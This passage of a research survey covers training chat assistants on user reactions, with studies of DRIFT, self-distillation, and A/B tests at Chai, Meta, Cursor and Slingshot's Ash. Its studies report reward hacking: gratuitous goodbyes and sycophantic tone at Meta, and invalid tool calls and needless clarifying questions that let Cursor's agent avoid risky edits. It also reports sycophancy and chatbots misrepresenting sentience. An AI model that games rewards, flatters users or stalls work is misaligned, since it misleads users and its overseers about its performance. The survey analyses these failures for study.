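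After two rounds of training on all the conversations in which users were dissatisfied, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 9.0 points, but its length-adjusted rate rose by only 3.0, so much of the raw gain may reflect longer answers. Training the model instead to prefer answers that users liked over its own lowered the WildBench score to 37.9. Those liked answers came from older versions of ChatGPT, so this method may have trained a newer model to copy a weaker one.

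It is less clear that the users' complaints mattered. The results were nearly as good when the model wrote its preferred answers without seeing the complaints. DRIFT also improved models when GPT-4, instead of users, had chosen the rejected answers. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 4.2 points on WildBench after two rounds with GPT-4's choices and 3.2 with all the users' complaints. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning to prefer the model's own answers to worse ones from other models. Training with random ChatGPT answers as the rejected ones would show how much users' dissatisfaction added.

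### Rewritten answers

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps train a model. They gave GPT-4o-mini the request, the disliked answer and the complaint, had it write a better answer, and then trained a small model on these answers. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini answer the same requests from scratch, and also answer a random sample of requests. The table shows the results with 20,000 conversations from WildChat.

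| Answers used for training | MT-Bench: Vicuna / Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna / Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 / 3.09 | 26.0 / −19.0 |
| Random requests, from scratch | 6.19 / 5.96 | 28.7 / 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, from scratch | 6.38 / 5.77 | 28.0 / 51.7 |
| The same requests, using the complaints | 6.86 / 6.32 | 23.4 / 31.8 |

When the training answers used the complaints, scores rose on the short questions and fell on the complex ones. The results with LMSYS conversations were similar, except that using the complaints made no difference to Mistral's MT-Bench score. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench after training on answers that used the complaints than it did with no further training.

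A likely reason is that the model learns to answer the original request as if it had already seen the complaint. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the model learns to give a vegan recipe to someone who asked only for pasta. This may help with short, vague questions, where guessing at unstated wishes is useful. Liu and colleagues suggest that this training hurts performance on WildBench because the requests there already state what the user wants.

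Their comparison of the rewritten answers supports this. A reward model given the complaint scored the answer that used it above the one written from scratch 48% of the time. When given only the original request, it did so 19% of the time.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* reports better results from a different kind of rewriting. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B revise its own answers using the follow-up messages, then trained it with DPO to prefer each revision to the original. They discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original, and found this filtering essential. In a math test, simulated users pointed out the faulty step in 10,000 wrong solutions. Training on the revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

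Those comments were based on human checks of every step, so they were more reliable than ordinary complaints. They were also about errors in the answer rather than preferences the user hadn't stated, so the model could learn to avoid those errors without guessing what the user wanted.

### Self-distillation

Distillation normally trains one model to reproduce another's probabilities. In self-distillation, the model learns from itself, with extra information in its prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the follow-up message as that information:

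1. The model answers request x with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and the user replies with message o.
2. The researchers add o to the original request, with a note that it is a future message and should guide the answer.
3. The model recalculates the probability of each token in the answer it already gave, without writing a new one.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the follow-up raised its probability, and less likely if the follow-up lowered it.

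The training signal for token i is the change in its log-probability:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁).

Here is the water example with invented probabilities:

| Token | Before the complaint | After the complaint | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.31 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

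The comma gets the strongest signal because the answer should have stopped there. The later words get weaker signals because "is" and "wet" are still natural after "YES, water". Training makes the comma less likely, so the model is more likely to stop after "YES" the next time someone asks for one word. Labeling the whole answer "bad" would have made "YES" less likely too.

On average, these updates move the probabilities the model assigns without seeing the follow-up toward those it assigns after seeing it. The model that has seen the follow-up stays fixed during each update, so it acts as a teacher. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities hardly differ and the model learns little. When a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27\*4?", the signals were close to zero throughout.

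Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification. They assume that the model treats the follow-up as evidence and applies Bayes' rule:

π(y|x,o) ∝ π(y|x) p(o|x,y).

They also assume that users choose replies in proportion to p(o|x) exp(r(x,y,o)), where r is the user's hidden reward. The average change in the whole answer's log-probability is then r(x,y) − log Z(x,y), where Z is a normalizing term, so training on this change can be seen as raising the user's reward.

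But the assumptions do not fit the water example. Under Bayes' rule, the complaint would make "YES, water is wet." more likely, because that kind of answer provokes it. The method works because the model treats the complaint as an instruction, which the theory does not describe.

### Results of self-distillation

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contained about 50,000 follow-ups. Scores are shown before and after training.

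| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Following instructions | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

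All four models improved on AlpacaEval 2 and instruction-following, mostly by small amounts. With AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the 2.6-point gain for Qwen3-8B is much less certain than the 8.2-point gain for Qwen3-4B. However, Qwen3-4B got worse at the hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less reliable at working out what a user's follow-up implies.

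The gains did not come from copying the logged answers, since training Qwen3-4B to imitate them lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. The choice of conversations mattered. Qwen3-8B scored 51.9 on AlpacaEval and 14.0 on hard prompts when trained on conversations selected for feedback, compared with 50.7 and 13.4 when trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

Self-distillation can also learn too much from a follow-up message. If a user asks for a friendly email and then for a formal version, the informal words get negative signals even though the first draft matched the request. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, address this by splitting each follow-up into parts and labeling them. A part is a "fix", such as a factual correction, if every valid answer to the original request had to satisfy it. It is a "spec", such as a request for a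 kitchen analogy, if only some valid answers would satisfy it. An unrelated request, such as one for a poem, is "null".

Fixes change the model's default behavior through self-distillation. Specs train a separate component that reads each new request and draft answer and predicts whether a similar refinement would help. The model itself has to classify each part as a fix or a spec, so an error could still turn one user's wish into default behavior.

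The follow-up may also contain information that self-distillation does not use. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) found only modest improvements when AI agents learned through self-distillation from the results of their actions. It proposes also training the model to predict the feedback.

None of these methods can separate good user preferences from bad ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could use follow-up messages to steer a model toward unsafe behavior. Wang and colleagues found no increase in toxic answers or in successful attempts to bypass safety rules after DRIFT training, but the users in their data were not trying to manipulate the training.

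### Why the results are hard to compare

The studies by Liu and colleagues and by Kleine Buening and colleagues seem to disagree about whether complaints are useful, but they differ in method, models and benchmarks. Liu and colleagues trained older models to imitate whole new answers, while Kleine Buening and colleagues used self-distillation to adjust the probabilities of tokens in existing answers. The difference in method or in models could explain the results. This kind of training can help with complex requests, since DRIFT improved WildBench scores using conversations from the same source.

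Stronger teachers make the effect of feedback harder to see. Mistral's WildBench score rose by 75 points when it was trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests, without any feedback. Because imitation alone can raise scores that much, comparing a trained model with the original is almost no help in measuring the value of user complaints. The useful comparison is with a model trained on answers the same teacher wrote without seeing the complaints, and by that comparison the complaints lowered the WildBench score.

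The public logs are also old. WildChat's answers in these studies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and more than half of the LMSYS conversations used Vicuna-13B. A newer model may not make the mistakes those users complained about, so training on the complaints could teach it little. It might also make mistakes that don't appear in the logs. A company could avoid this problem by training on recent logs from its own assistant, so the public results may understate what it could achieve.

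Most of the benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and its ratings may not match the user's preferences. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 often rated an ordinary answer above one written to suit the user's wishes, unless it was given a list of those wishes. With the list, it agreed with human judges 57% of the time, while human judges agreed with each other 63% of the time. A method that served the original users better could therefore score lower on a benchmark whose judge isn't told what they wanted.

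Chen and colleagues ran the only one of these studies that repeatedly gave the retrained model back to people and measured whether it served them better. The WildChat users who complained never saw the improved answers. Even if they had, their approval would apply only to requests they had already explained. To find out whether training improves ordinary use, a developer has to give some users the new model, keep others on the old one, and compare the results.

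## Live experiments that reward user reactions

Companies usually make this comparison with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two or more versions of a product. Random assignment gives each version the same mix of people and first requests, apart from chance differences. This avoids the error in the earlier copying example, where model A looked better than model B only because it received more factual questions. If users' reactions to the versions differ by more than chance would explain, something about the version caused the difference, though that could be its speed rather than its answers.

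### Early tests at Chai

Chai's 30-day test included the two reward models described earlier and a third, which Irvine and colleagues trained to predict whether a user would continue and not regenerate. The table shows changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Regenerations | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
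| Continue | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

If 10% of new users normally remained active at day 30, a 30.3% increase would mean that 13% did. Each version had at least 10,000 new users, so the increase is good evidence that choosing different replies brought more people back. Rewarding continuation reduced regenerations at least as much as rewarding replies that users would not regenerate, so the rewarded signal is not always the one that changes most.

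Chai also asked users to rate 5% of responses from one to four stars, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars. Choosing replies likely to get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, compared with 1.2% for choosing replies likely to get four, so avoiding bad replies may have mattered more than finding excellent ones.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of Meta AI, a general assistant, can press and hold a message to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, call this an implicit signal, but it is borderline. Adding a heart is as deliberate as pressing thumbs-up, yet people often do it to end a conversation warmly rather than to grade an answer. About 0.1% of messages get a heart, which makes hearts even rarer than ratings on Cider Chat.

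The researchers chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention, defined as being active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. After adjusting for first-day usage, they found that people whose share of hearts that day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

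They then trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had hearts. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

To check whether the reward model could predict live results, Meta used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave heart reactions in past A/B tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. However, Meta had not trained those versions to earn hearts, so the check doesn't show how well the score predicts live results once a model is trained to raise it.

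For the main experiment, Meta trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. It weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
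| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, so the reward model ranked the three versions correctly and was roughly right about the size of the changes.

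The 28% increase in hearts is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 9.7% increase is less certain. Its p-value is 0.034, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts. If correlation among a user's reactions raised the variance by more than about 17%, the 9.7% increase would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The 28% increase would remain significant even if the variance were eight times as high.

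Helpfulness fell by 0.25 points in the version with the highest weight on hearts. By the Bradley–Terry rule, a gap of that size on every prompt would mean annotators preferred the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. Safety violations rose by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues note that users rarely react positively to refusals, even appropriate ones, so the heart score sometimes penalized refusing.

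### What training on hearts changed

The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone with more exclamation marks. Answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people were already most likely to give them.

The training also led to reward hacking. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

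In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, probably because people add hearts at the end of a conversation, when an assistant also tends to say goodbye. If so, the end of the conversation is a confounder, and adding a goodbye in the middle wouldn't necessarily get a heart.

Even if it did, goodbyes would explain little of the 28% increase. The share of messages with "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points, and doubling the chance of a heart on those messages would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from something else, most likely the change in tone. Removing the goodbyes would therefore fix the most obvious fault but leave most of the effect of training on hearts.

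Another Meta team used predicted user reactions only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward, and took its main reward from annotators' preferences. *CharacterFlywheel* covers social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict reactions from the activity instead of the quality of the answer. It could also rely too much on the user's mood in earlier turns.

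Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in the amount of use among those who used them. The exception was version 12. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time, a higher rate than for any successful version, but on internal test conversations it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, regular use hardly changed (+0.05%) and the amount of use fell by 2.9%.

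The team concluded that the model had overfitted to the reward, and now aims for a preference rate below 65%. The failure shows why Meta's correlation of 0.95 may not hold for a heavily optimized model. A score that predicts reactions well across ordinary versions can stop doing so once a model is trained to raise it.

### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses user reactions as a direct reward for its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company's 2026 account by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing a retrained version as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, and updates the model. It then runs benchmarks to check for serious regressions before release.

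Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data comes from the model being trained, which avoids much of the trouble with old logs. The rewards are still noisy enough to require large batches, so one programmer's reactions would not be enough to train a personal version this way. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organizations, which would have more data than one programmer.

In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes, margins of error or test duration. Response times also fell by 10.3%, so some of the improvement could have come from speed.

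The test also doesn't show whether retraining so often helps. *AIGQ* (2026) tested that separately for suggested searches on the shopping site Taobao. In a ten-day A/B test, daily updates based on clicks consistently raised the click rate. But clicks on suggestions arrive quickly and are easy to count, so this is only weak evidence that frequent retraining would help a coding agent.

Cursor reports two cases of reward hacking. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded examples in which a call was invalid. Other failed attempts at a task received a negative reward, but those with invalid calls did not, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

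In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and its editing rate began to fall. For example, if a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1, and a question earns nothing, then an edit with a 30% chance of being good has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Asking a question is better, even when the request is perfectly clear. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function. It could not simply penalize all questions, because some requests are ambiguous.

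Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate it. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but a summary measure, such as the share of edits users keep, can still hide the problem. For example, an agent might make one edit for each of 100 tasks, 60 easy and 40 hard, with users keeping 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the hard ones, or 74% overall. If the agent asks needless questions instead of editing on half of the hard tasks, the share kept rises to 80% (64 of 80), even though users get 10 fewer useful edits.

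### When users change their requests

Users can also change the mix of tasks. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which a better model gets a lower copy rate. Everyone starts by asking for a routine email, and both models write a usable draft 90% of the time. The better model's draft is excellent 80% of the time, and the other model's 10%. Users who get an excellent draft then ask for help with a difficult email, those who get a merely usable one ask for another routine email, and the rest leave.

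On difficult emails, the better model writes a usable draft 70% of the time and the other model 30%. But eight-ninths of the better model's second requests are difficult, compared with one-ninth of the other's. If users copy every usable draft, the copy rates for the second request are

Better model: 1/9 × 0.90 + 8/9 × 0.70 = 72.2%

Other model: 8/9 × 0.90 + 1/9 × 0.30 = 83.3%.

Li separates this 11.1-point deficit into two effects. The better model would have scored 4.4 points higher on the requests that the other model received, but it received harder requests, which lowered its rate by 15.6 points. An A/B test measures the sum of the two, which is a real effect of releasing the model but a misleading measure of its quality.

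A model could exploit the same effect by suggesting easy follow-up tasks, which would raise its copy rate without improving any answer. An improvement may also go unnoticed at first if users of the old model have learned not to ask for what the new one can do. Li recommends reporting results for each type of task, which would show that the better model was at least as good on both kinds of email. Developers would still have to choose the right categories, since putting all emails into a single "writing" category would hide the difference.

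### Kept edits and expressions of feeling

An edit that stays in the code is usually better evidence of usefulness than a heart reaction. Code that doesn't work tends to cause trouble for whoever keeps it, which gives them a reason to remove it. A heart takes no effort to give, and users can give one to a pleasant but false answer. Some bad edits will still survive because nobody checked them, and people may delete good code when their plans change.

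Task-related reactions also depend on the interface. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), from Microsoft, describes a model that suggests code as a programmer types. Dismissed suggestions per user fell by 10.06% with a new model and changes to how the editor displayed suggestions, but the drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The amount of code that users accepted and kept also appeared to fall slightly, though not significantly. In another comparison, Microsoft kept the model unchanged and reduced dismissals by 22.4% by not showing ignored suggestions again. Fewer dismissals can therefore result from better suggestions or from showing users fewer unwanted ones.

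Microsoft trained this model on grades from a language model and evaluated it on people's reactions. Its A/B test is therefore a more independent check than Meta's, where hearts were both the training target and the main result. Testing on several signals that weren't used in training makes it harder to mistake a gain on the training signal alone for a general improvement.

Combining several signals can also help when none is convincing alone. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports a live test of AI search answers on the Chinese platform RedNote. More users spent time reading the answers, and fewer reworded their searches. Answers that were harder to follow could also have increased reading, but they would probably have increased rewording too.

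In companionship or casual chat, the assistant makes no edits for the user to keep, and there is often no task to finish. Part of the purpose is to make the user feel better. The user's expressions of feeling may therefore be the most relevant evidence available, but they are poor evidence of whether the assistant's advice was sound.

### Retention and benefit

The association Meta found between hearts and retention does not show that its new versions brought more people back. That association is for a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with hearts, but the best result in the A/B test was an increase of 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused retention, an increase that small would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%.

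Slingshot AI measured retention directly in a live test of Ash, its mental health chatbot. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 user behaviors, including expressing an insight, complaining, ending a session and returning. They combined 26 of these predictions into one reward, using hand-chosen weights.

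Zhu and colleagues first tried different rewards on simulated users, with a separate model predicting whether each user would return. The combined reward raised the predicted return rate by 1.54 percentage points, compared with 1.47 for rewarding only agreement with the chatbot and 0.78 for rewarding only predicted return visits. But rewarding only agreement also shortened users' messages by 2.4 words on average and reduced signs of distress, which they interpret as users revealing less rather than feeling better. A developer who measured only retention and distress would have considered rewarding agreement a success.

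The live test ran for three weeks and compared the existing chatbot with a version trained on the combined reward, with about 6,700 users each. Retention was 2.15 percentage points higher for the trained version after one day and 2.60 points higher after seven. The standard error of each difference is at most about 0.86 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Users' messages, as classified by language models, also showed more insight, appreciation and positive emotion. Users agreed with the chatbot more often, which could reflect a better working relationship or more flattery.

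The test did not measure whether users' depression improved. Zhu and colleagues explain that questionnaires burden users and that dropouts would bias the results. They argue that users have to return to benefit, and cite an association between using Ash more and improvement in depression. But people who are getting better may also find it easier to keep using an app, and users can return without benefiting.

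Longer use can accompany harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest. They continued for more than 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, but if such messages do keep people talking, rewarding conversation length could encourage them. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy in 2025 had looked good in A/B tests.

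A developer could find out whether people are better off by keeping the random assignment but measuring a different outcome. A tutoring assistant's users could take a test without its help a month later, and a sample of Ash's users could complete a depression questionnaire whether or not they still used the app. The developer would need to follow up with people who had left, because otherwise a version that drove away its unhappiest users could appear to improve users' health.

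Meta's 28% increase in hearts is an average. It could mean that many people gave hearts slightly more often, or that a few users who wanted companionship gave many more while others found the new tone irritating. Each person used only one version, so the overall rate of hearts can't show who would have preferred the other version.

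## Differences between users and calibration for each one

A developer has to interpret a person's own reactions to learn which version that person would prefer, and people use the same buttons differently. One person may regenerate a third of all answers out of habit, while another may never notice the regenerate button.

### How much people differ

Personality seems to explain only a little of the difference. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) used an experimental Amazon chatbot that told users a story about a party and asked questions about extraversion, such as whether they liked parties, and agreeableness, such as whether they would check on a guest who looked sad. Of 760 people, 532 agreed to hear the story, and 233 of those rated the conversation from 1 to 5. The researchers could score the personalities of 195.

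More agreeable people gave higher ratings. On a scale from 0 to 2, each extra point of agreeableness went with 0.32 more stars (p = 0.02). Each extra point of extraversion went with 0.22 more (p = 0.098), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.47, so extraversion might not matter or might matter more than agreeableness. Together the two traits explained 4.5% of the variance in ratings. People who heard the story also gave higher ratings than those who declined (3.63 compared with 3.00) and rated more often (44% compared with 32%), so the 195 people were not typical users.

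That study was about ratings, while *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (Abukar, Zhai and Fu, 2026) covered behavior. In it, 26 people used three assistants with different styles to plan a trip, choose a phone and check a claim about a detox diet. Neither extraversion nor conscientiousness reliably predicted how many messages people sent, how often they followed up or how long they stayed. With 26 people, a correlation below about 0.39 would not have been significant at the 5% level, so weaker relationships could exist. The style people trusted most depended on the task. They preferred a lively assistant for the trip, a plain one for the phone and a methodical one for the diet.

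People can still differ a lot in ways that personality doesn't explain. In a 2022 paper on GitHub Copilot, also titled *Reading Between the Lines*, 21 programmers saw about 49 suggestions each, and their acceptance rates ranged from 14.3% to 60.7%. If they had all shared the same underlying rate, chance would typically have produced a range of about 26 percentage points rather than 46. Experience may explain some of the remaining variation, since 11 of them had never used Copilot before.

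*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which agreement with a chatbot's wrong answers varied more between participants (variance 2.02) than between questions (0.40). If these variances are on the log-odds scale, as is usual for this kind of analysis, and an average participant agreed half the time, a participant one standard deviation more trusting would agree 81% of the time and one a standard deviation less trusting would agree 19% of the time. Chang and colleagues found that reading habits also vary widely. But no public log study appears to measure how much of the variation in regenerating or correcting answers comes from differences between users.

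### Calibrating to one person's habits

A hierarchical model can combine one person's record with everyone else's. It assumes that each user has their own regeneration rate and that these rates follow a distribution across the population, which the developer estimates from all users' logs. Suppose the average rate is 10% and the distribution is Beta(2, 18), which gives the rates a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If a user has regenerated k of n answers, the estimate of their rate is

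(2 + k)/(20 + n).

The population therefore counts as much as 20 answers from the user, 2 of which they regenerated. For a user who regenerates 6 of their first 20 answers, the estimate is 8/40 = 20%, halfway between their own 30% and the population's 10%. If they keep regenerating 30% of answers, their own record gradually takes over:

| Answers | Regenerations | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
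| 10 | 3 | 16.7% |
| 20 | 6 | 20% |
| 100 | 30 | 26.7% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 29.6% |

Now suppose the assistant tries a new style after the first 20 answers, and the user regenerates 4 of the next 10. Compared with the population's rate, this looks alarming:

(0.4 − 0.1)/√(0.1 × 0.9/10) = 3.2 standard deviations.

Compared with the user's estimated rate, it is much less surprising:

(0.4 − 0.2)/√(0.2 × 0.8/10) = 1.6 standard deviations.

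Suppose a user regenerates 4 of 10 answers written in a new style. Someone who usually regenerates 10% of answers would regenerate at least that many by chance only 1.3% of the time, but someone who usually regenerates 20% would do so 12% of the time. For the second user, 4 regenerations is 1.6 standard deviations above the expected 2. Even this overstates the evidence against the new style, because the 20% rate is estimated from a short record. Allowing for that uncertainty lowers the difference to 1.4 standard deviations.

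Centering on a user's own rate also hides a user who is always dissatisfied. One person might regenerate 30% of answers because they like a choice of drafts, and another because they write in a language the assistant handles badly. After 1,000 answers, the model's expected rate is about 30% for both, so neither looks unhappy. The calibrated signal can show whether a new style is better or worse than what the user is used to, but not whether the usual answers are good.

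Interpreting a user's regenerations requires some evidence from outside the regeneration log. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe how ChatGPT in 2023 asked users who regenerated an answer whether the new one was better, worse or the same. Someone who mostly answers "better" is probably getting poor first answers, while someone who mostly answers "same" may just like to see other versions. A few replies could help the developer interpret hundreds of the same user's regenerations without a reply, but only for users who sometimes answer the question.

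A user's normal rate can also drift. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a study from Apple, found that people adjust the scope and wording of their requests as they discover what an assistant can't do. A user's regeneration rate could therefore fall because they have given up on difficult requests, and they would look increasingly satisfied when compared with their own past.

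### How few reactions one person supplies

The Cider Chat data in the 2025 paper *Reading Between the Lines* suggests how slowly evidence about one person accumulates. Over nine weeks, the average user's 97 turns contained about 7 messages that a language model labeled negative, 1 that it labeled positive, and 0.6 thumbs ratings. The model missed some reactions, since two researchers who checked samples agreed with 85% of its negative labels but only 75% of its neutral ones. If those samples were typical, the average user had about 18 more reactions among the turns labeled neutral.

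Seven complaints are too few to compare two styles. Suppose one style causes twice as many complaints as another and the user sees both equally often. On average, the complaints would split 4.7 to 2.3, and the gap of 2.3 would be smaller than its standard error of about 2.6. The gap would reach twice its standard error after 36 complaints, which would take more than ten months at this rate.

These were also the heavier users, because the researchers included only people with more than 10 requests in the nine weeks, a cutoff based on the median. If 8% of turns contain a detectable reaction, someone with 10 turns would produce less than one on average. For many people, then, a personal estimate will stay close to the population average unless each reaction provides more information than a button press.

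### Learning from edits

An edit says more because it shows what the user wanted instead. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, present a framework called PRELUDE, in which an assistant infers a person's preferences from their edits and tries to reduce the editing they have to do. Their algorithm for this, CIPHER, works as follows:

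1. When a new request arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier requests (one or five of them) and retrieves the preferences it inferred from each.
2. A language model combines these preferences into one description and uses it to write the answer.
3. The user edits the answer. The cost is the number of tokens they insert, delete or replace.
4. If the user changed a lot, the language model guesses a preference that would explain the edits, such as "bullet points", and stores it. If they changed little, CIPHER stores the preference it had just used.

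The language model stays the same, and the user can read and correct the stored preferences. In the main test, GPT-4 played a user whose preferences depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a second-person story for Reddit posts. CIPHER had to work out from the text which preference applied. The table shows the total tokens edited over 200 rounds.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
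|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER (best version for each task) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Given the true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 32% for summaries and 73% for emails. Using a single preference for everything increased editing of summaries by 20%, because a style that suits one type of document can be wrong for another. Abukar and colleagues also found that real people's preferred style changed with the task. Calibrating only to the person could therefore work worse than not calibrating at all.

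The checks of CIPHER with people were small. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's to the best rival method's in 11 pairs. Three other people edited summaries, but the researchers told them which preferences to apply. Neither check tested whether CIPHER could learn someone's own preferences from their edits. The method also treats an unedited answer as a success, although a busy person may send a draft they dislike.

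An assistant can learn from an edit in several ways. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare three:

- **Supervision:** imitate the edited text.
- **Preference:** learn that the edited text is better than the original.
- **Cost:** learn to predict how much editing an answer will need, and write answers that need less.

The best way to learn from users' edits depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. Let γ be the minimum probability that a user's edit produces the ideal answer. Under the paper's assumptions, one round of editing leaves at most 1 − γ of the distance between the assistant's answers and the ideal ones. If γ is 0.25, the edited texts could still be 75% as far from the ideal as the originals, and an assistant that learns to imitate them would get no closer. Learning from preferences avoids this limit because it needs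 only the direction of improvement, but the logged answers have to cover the kinds of answers the assistant might give.

To test this, the researchers simulated a strong user who applied all their preferences in every edit and a weak user who applied only some of them each time. They trained models on 20,000 edited summaries from each user, then had the strong user edit the models' new summaries. The scores are the number of tokens edited divided by the number of tokens in the answer.

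| Training | Strong user's edits | Weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Supervision | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation worked much better with thorough edits, as the theory predicts. Combining imitation with preference learning worked best for summaries. For emails, preference learning alone did about as well as the combination with the strong user's edits (0.34 for both) and much better with the weak user's (0.34 compared with 0.49, where lower is better). The researchers did not test learning from cost, which was difficult to implement.

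Nobody would edit 20,000 summaries for one assistant, but Misra and colleagues also tried a method that needs far less personal data. It starts with several models trained in different ways and uses the edits from 200 new requests to learn which one suits the user. This reduced editing of summaries to 0.28 and 0.44, which is more editing than with the combined method but much less than with no training. A company could similarly train a few models on pooled data and use each person's edits only to choose among them. However, the simulated users all had the same preferences, and the paper leaves a study with people to future work.

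### Personas and user-conditioned rewards

Most users of a chat assistant don't edit its text where the developer can see it, but their earlier conversations may show what they like. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes a method from Meta in which a language model summarizes each user's history in a short description called a persona. Based on these personas, 50% of a sample of 5,000 WildChat users seemed to prefer expansive answers and 36% concise ones. They differed less on tone, with 85% preferring a serious one and 5% a casual one. Nobody asked the users to confirm these inferred preferences.

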